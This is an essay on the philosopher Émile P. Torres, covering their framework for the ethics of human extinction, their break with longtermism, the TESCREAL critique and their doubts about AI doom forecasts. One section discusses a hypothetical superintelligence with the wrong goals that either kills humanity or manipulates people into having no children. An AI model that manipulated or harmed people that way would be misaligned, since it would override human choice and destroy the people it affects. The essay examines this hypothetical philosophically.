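People had little reason to ask whether human extinction would be wrong while they thought it impossible, which helps to explain why philosophy had no tradition of writing on the question. Torres named the subject existential ethics and set out a framework for it in *Human Extinction*, then in three journal papers in 2025: one in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, *Four Key Concepts*, and one in a bioethics journal about extinction caused by artificial superintelligence.

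The framework starts from a distinction between going extinct, a process, and being extinct, the state that follows. Dying and being dead differ in the same way. A person may fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or may fear both.

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad in so far as it made people suffer or cut their lives short. Equivalence views hold that only the harms of going extinct make extinction bad, and that the absence of people afterwards adds nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that it is good to make existing people happy, but neither good nor bad to create new happy people. His view implies that people would do nothing wrong if they all freely chose to have no children.

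Further-loss views hold that being extinct is bad as well. The best-known argument comes from Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. Most people therefore think the step from peace to the first war is worse. Parfit thought the step from the first war to the second was far worse, because it also rules out everyone who would have lived later. The astronomer Carl Sagan had estimated how many people that would be. If humanity lasts another 10 million years and people live for 100 years, there is time for 100,000 successive lifetimes. With about 5 billion people alive at any time, that makes 500 trillion people.

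Further-loss theorists don't have to count future happiness, though. Some point to unfinished projects, such as world peace or a complete theory of the universe. Others argue that humans may be the only beings anywhere who can act for moral reasons. The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that extinction would make the dead die a second time, since nobody would be left to remember them.

Pro-extinctionists believe that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some think life is bad by its nature, others think it is bad as things have turned out, and others object to what humans do to other species. Almost all reject killing. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children. The Gaia Liberation Front is a rare exception and has called for engineered plagues.

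### Extinction by superintelligence

In the bioethics article, Torres applies the three views to a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals. The machine is a useful example because it could end humanity in very different ways, but Torres does not expect this to happen. Their fear of superintelligence had faded since 2016, and by 2025 they were "quite skeptical" of such forecasts. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres names nuclear conflict and climate change as the most obvious threats.

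| What the machine does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | As bad as a catastrophe can be, because the death toll is the highest possible | Very bad, and the lost future may be much worse than the deaths | The killing is very bad and people should try to prevent it, but the empty world is an improvement |
| Persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children | Not bad | Still very bad | Very good |
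| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad if death harms the person who dies; Epicurus thought it does not | Very bad either way | Wrong for most, since it cuts lives short, though the result is an improvement |

The second case separates the views most clearly, but it is also the least realistic. The machine in Torres's example has a "superpower" of social manipulation, and a choice people are manipulated into making is not obviously free. The last generation might also suffer badly. Torres argues elsewhere in the article that knowing the world is ending could cause a despair that ordinary disasters do not, because nobody could take comfort in knowing that life would go on. Benatar concedes that the final people's lives might be miserable enough to justify having a few more children, so that extinction is phased in gradually. So even on an equivalence view, a voluntary extinction would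 be harmless only if the last people were content and had someone to look after them.

The verdicts also depend on what "human" means. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If the machine counted as human, it could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Someone who wants to replace the species can therefore claim to oppose human extinction, just as someone who wants to preserve it can. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes up this ambiguity in *‘Humanity’*, drawing on a 2023 Aeon essay by Torres.

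Torres therefore classes many transhumanists as pro-extinctionists. This is fair to those who say that *Homo sapiens* should give way to something better, but less fair to those who would like posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side. Torres replies that the species would probably not survive under posthuman rule, but that is a prediction, not a description of what these people want. By the same standard, Torres was a pro-extinctionist in 2016, while still hoping for an enhanced successor species.

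In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) responds sharply to the article, objecting that Torres did not review bioethicists' work before saying they had neglected the subject. His two literature searches returned 259 and 174 results, which shows that people write about superintelligence and ethics but not that anyone had already compared these positions. He also finds it unclear why these three views should be the main ones. A simple answer, though Torres doesn't put it this way, is that once everyone is gone, the state of the world is either worse for it, better for it or neither.

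Vilaça's objection to Torres's labels is stronger. Torres had cited a paper by Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza as an example of "digital eugenics", a term Torres elsewhere applies to people who want to do away with biology. Vilaça replies that he and Lavazza asked only what could be saved by creating artificial successors if human extinction were already imminent and unavoidable. He is defending his own work, but if his description is accurate, Torres's label does not fit.

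### Torres's own view

Torres describes themselves as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". They think equivalence views are probably the most correct, but have some sympathy with all three pro-extinctionist arguments and with certain further-loss views, including one they call humanism. Taken strictly, these positions contradict each other, since being extinct can't both add nothing and add something. The sympathies make more sense as a sign of uncertainty. Torres is also inclined to think that the world is very bad, because suffering counts for more than happiness, but adds that they could be wrong.

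Torres says they are not a pro-extinctionist, and they favour measures to prevent catastrophes, above all those that could kill everyone. They give the same answer to anyone who finds the position nihilistic. On an equivalence view, extinction would be terrible because of what would happen to actual people, and Torres thinks most of us underestimate this because we can't feel the size of large numbers. They suggest writing out a million deaths as 100,000 deaths, plus another 100,000, and so on, until the total begins to register.

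The answer is a good one for any extinction that involves killing, but it does not cover voluntary extinction. The publisher's description of *Human Extinction* limits the claim that extinction would be very bad to "most" circumstances. Anyone who thinks it would be sad if music and science ended, even by free choice, needs some version of a further-loss view.

In practice, the disagreement is mostly about priorities. If being extinct is by far the worst part of extinction, even a tiny reduction in the risk can outweigh a lot of good done now. In *Four Key Concepts*, Torres cites the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country matters more than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are better placed to influence the long-term future. Torres rejects the premise about extinction. In AMA Journal of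 Ethics' *Author Interview* (2025), they say they see no sudden jump in badness between 99% and 100% of people dying, and would not strongly prioritise preventing extinction over dealing with global poverty, climate change or factory farming.

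## The break with longtermism and the work as a public critic

Torres had begun to criticise longtermism in public by the time they started the doctorate in 2020. Their textbook on existential risk came out in October 2017. Four years later, in an Aeon essay called "Against longtermism", Torres described themselves as a former longtermist and the view as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". A MetaFilter thread, *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), opened with the passage. Torres's writing between the textbook and the essay suggests that their views changed gradually, and they had already left another movement.

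### Leaving New Atheism

Torres had written *The End* partly to bring New Atheists and existential-risk scholars together. In July 2017, three months before the textbook appeared, Torres broke with the New Atheists in the Salon article *From the Enlightenment to the Dark Ages*. Torres called having stayed until that year "an extraordinary personal embarrassment".

Torres's main complaint in the essay was that the New Atheist movement, though devoted to evidence, ignored inconvenient evidence. Peter Boghossian and James Lindsay had placed a hoax paper in an academic journal to discredit gender studies. Torres argued that their case against the field rested on a factual error, and that no leading New Atheist had acknowledged it. Torres also accused the writer Sam Harris of taking a firm position on race, genes and IQ, where experts disagree. Harris has said that critics misrepresented his views.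 Torres also accused the movement of flirting with misogyny for years.

Torres remained an atheist, so this quarrel was with the movement's conduct rather than its central belief. Torres later objected to both the conduct and the central belief of the longtermist movement.

### When the views changed

Torres first clearly disagreed with Bostrom in a 2018 article on space colonisation. Bostrom had proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which says to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He also thought that most of the future's potential value lay in settling space. Torres drew on theories of war between states to argue that settled worlds might fight catastrophic wars, and concluded that the longer humanity put off colonisation, the better. This was a large departure from the field's hopes, but a longtermist could accept it because the argument was still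 about the far future.

Torres still sounded like a member of the field in a May 2019 interview on Goodpods, which introduces them as a visiting researcher at Cambridge and covers apocalyptic terrorists and superintelligence.

Torres dates the break to just after this. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, a 2025 interview for the magazine Tribune, they told Midlane that they first criticised longtermism publicly at the end of 2019. They said that three or four months at Cambridge, which might have strengthened their faith, did "basically the opposite" and left them thinking that something was wrong. The texts fit this account, although it does not specify what at Cambridge had troubled Torres.

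By May 2021, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum had posted *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. In July 2021, Torres argued against longtermism for a general audience in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs. Torres ridicules the hope that a friendly superintelligence would make every other risk manageable, and writes that "superintelligent machines aren't going to save us". Two years earlier, Torres had seen such a machine as the only plausible protection from people with doomsday weapons.

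"Former longtermist" seems a fair description of Torres. Torres distinguishes moderate longtermism, in which the long-term future is *a* key priority, from radical longtermism, in which it is *the* key priority. The 2017 textbook is close to the moderate version, since it placed avoiding existential catastrophe among humanity's highest moral priorities. Torres told Midlane that they had also been a "true believer" in much of the surrounding worldview, and that cost was the main reason they had not signed up to have their body frozen.

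In the same interview, Torres said the job with Ray Kurzweil was for *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which came out in 2024. Torres therefore probably did the work after 2016, which would explain why author notes from around that year don't mention it.

### People as containers

In the Current Affairs essay, Torres argues that people matter equally whenever they live, and that this is a good reason to make sacrifices to address climate change. But Torres rejects the claim that it would be a terrible loss if future people never existed.

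Torres told Robinson (2023), in *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, that the utilitarianism behind longtermism treats people as containers of value, so it is good both to fill existing containers and to make new ones. On this view, failing to create a happy person is as bad as painlessly killing one, leaving aside side effects such as grief. People matter only as a means to a larger total of value.

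A comparison of two worlds shows where this can lead. One has a billion people with excellent lives, at welfare 100 each, and the other has a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at welfare 1 each.

| Way of counting | 1 billion people at welfare 100 | 1 trillion people at welfare 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1 |
| Total welfare above a threshold of 2 per person | 98 billion | −1 trillion |

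If only total well-being counts, the second world is ten times better, although everyone in it is far worse off. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

Many longtermists, including William MacAskill, do not accept that the second world must be better. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill gives weight to several theories and arrives at a compromise in which a new life adds value only if its welfare is above a low but positive threshold. The last row of the table shows how such a threshold can reverse the ranking. But his rejection is cautious, and he also signed a statement by 29 scholars saying that leading to the Repugnant Conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory.

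The *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* makes this reply more broadly, arguing that longtermist philosophers have largely acknowledged the limits of Bostrom's early arguments and restated the view so that it no longer needs total utilitarianism. Torres's quotations sometimes leave out this dependence on utilitarianism. The *Current Affairs* essay quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three, and four", but in his paper the sentence is about what follows for "standard utilitarians".

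So the container objection works against the total view, and against any longtermist who relies on it. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, for instance by preventing a lasting global dictatorship. Torres might well call that long-term thinking instead of longtermism, in which case much of the disagreement is about terminology.

### Small probabilities and utopian violence

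Torres's other main reason is that longtermism could be used to excuse terrible acts. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres uses an example from MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, who calculate that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, reducing the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). Torres imagines the two philosophers in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes this tiny reduction in risk. Torres says the philosophers would have to toss a coin by their own reasoning.

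Nearly all the value of the second button comes from people who would otherwise never exist. On average, it would save 80 of the 8 billion people now alive. Whether the buttons are equally good therefore depends on whether people matter only as containers for value, and someone who agrees with Torres that they don't would easily choose the first.

Torres thinks the same arithmetic makes climate change look minor. The essay quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying that a first assessment of an action can often ignore its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. Torres returned to the subject in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022). Torres conceded to Robinson that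 some longtermists do give money to relieve poverty, but worries about what someone who followed the theory consistently would do.

Such a person might go beyond neglect to violence. Torres told Robinson that history is full of movements that turned to war or terrorism because they expected a future of immense or infinite value, and that such an end seems to justify any means. Torres points out that Bostrom has kept pre-emptive violence and global surveillance open as options. The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who is sympathetic to the field, has also worried about what political leaders might do if they took Bostrom's arithmetic seriously.

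Torres made the same argument about apocalyptic religion in 2015 and here applies it to a secular belief. A few powerful believers would again be enough to make the belief dangerous, but Torres offers no case of a longtermist who has killed for longtermism. The Current Affairs essay acknowledges that some longtermists now say there should be limits on what anyone may do for the sake of the far future. It is unclear how well such limits would hold for someone who believed that 10⁵⁸ lives were at stake.

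Torres also argues that nobody can know what the world will be like in a million years, so it makes more sense to work on problems we understand, such as poverty and environmental destruction. This argument is persuasive against elaborate plans for the far future, but less so against efforts to prevent extinction, because the main long-term effect of extinction, that there would be no more people, is easy to predict.

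Torres thinks longtermism spreads because it suits the rich. Torres told Midlane that it gives billionaires a reason to think space travel and brain implants matter more than the 700 million people in extreme poverty. That may explain the view's popularity in Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

### Disputes with former colleagues

Torres says that leaving was professionally damaging. According to the Current Affairs essay, longtermists pressured three colleagues into backing out of joint projects after Torres self-published a short critique. Torres names neither the colleagues nor the people who applied the pressure, so the claim is hard to check or deny.

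Another dispute involves the Future of Life Institute, for which Torres had written in 2016. According to Torres's account, reported by Politico in November 2022, the institute pushed them out and took their articles off its website after they turned against its optimism about technology and urged a moratorium on AI development. This is only Torres's side, and it does not establish why the articles came down.

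The timing is also puzzling. Torres had dismissed moratoria in 2016 and was still doubtful in 2019, so if a moratorium was the issue, the falling-out probably came well after the articles. In March 2023, the institute itself published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. It may have changed its position or objected to something else Torres had said.

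### Essays, a newsletter and a podcast

Since the break, Torres has written mostly for general readers, including in Salon and Truthdig. Their criticism has widened from a philosophical doctrine to include the people and companies they believe it influences. In 2023 Torres told Robinson that effective altruism's approach had something appealing in it and that one might applaud its spirit. By the end of 2025 they had published a post titled "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult" in their free Substack newsletter, which Reletter's *Realtime Techpocalypse Newsletter* page lists as coming out twice a week.

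Torres started the podcast *Dystopia Now* with Kate Willett in 2025. When Midlane asked about its purpose, Torres answered, "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!" and then admitted this was a bit too grandiose.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early libertarian form of transhumanism, singularitarians look forward to superintelligence, and cosmists also want to re-engineer the universe. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one cluster, with roots in eugenics, that drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. Ozy Brennan objects in Asterisk that Torres's main argument for calling the cluster dangerous rests on its members' taste for wild thought experiments, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that torturing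 one person could be better than letting a vast number of people suffer something trivial. Torres's general answer, given to Midlane, is that the members' power is what matters, and that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all came out of the movement. This is a better argument because it rests on what members have done rather than on their thought experiments. But the label also covers Yudkowsky, who wants to stop those companies, so it is a poor guide to what any particular member will do.

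Torres's recent essays are mostly about the replacement of human beings. *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (Jacobin, November 2025) presents Torres's argument that many technology leaders want digital beings to succeed biological ones and see this as progress. In The Nation in July 2026, Torres argued that the "merge" with AI had already begun, as people grew used to a push to digitise everything, including themselves. Torres was by then an affiliate of Data & Society.

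These essays reflect a change in Torres's feelings as well as in their arguments. Torres told Midlane that they had expected to miss the sense of purpose and the promise of immortality, but didn't. "I like the way things are," they said, whereas in 2016 they had hoped that technology would redesign the human mind.

### Views on artificial intelligence

Torres continued to worry about superintelligence after abandoning longtermism. In August 2022, ten months after the Aeon essay, the Washington Post published Torres's article "How AI could accidentally extinguish mankind".

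The emphasis was different by May 2023, when many prominent researchers signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety on the risk of extinction from AI. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) quotes Torres's reaction. Torres said the elite care about extinction because it would affect them, while AI that harms marginalised people doesn't attract such signatures. Torres granted that marginalised people would lose too if AI killed everyone, but said they would also lose if preventing a hypothetical disaster took all the money and attention. The latter point depends on whether the two causes compete. A rule requiring companies to test their systems before release, for instance, could serve both.

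In January 2024, after a survey of AI researchers led to headlines about a 5% chance of extinction, Torres urged people not to panic, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in* (2024). A year later, the university reported Torres's warning that ventures such as Stargate, a huge data-centre project, risked environmental harm, social disruption and the capture of public policy.

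Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a much starker position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their position as the claim that the leading AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. A LessWrong review, *Book Review*, adds the condition that the builders use techniques similar to today's under conditions similar to today's. Torres doubts such forecasts and worries more about nuclear war and climate change.

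The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests, since Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the AI race and Torres has called for a moratorium. They differ more over what would count as success. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that nobody can control. Torres also fears a machine that does what its makers want, if they want a digital species to replace humanity. Torres's doubts about the forecasts will be less persuasive as AI systems improve, but the objection to replacing humanity does not depend on the forecasts.
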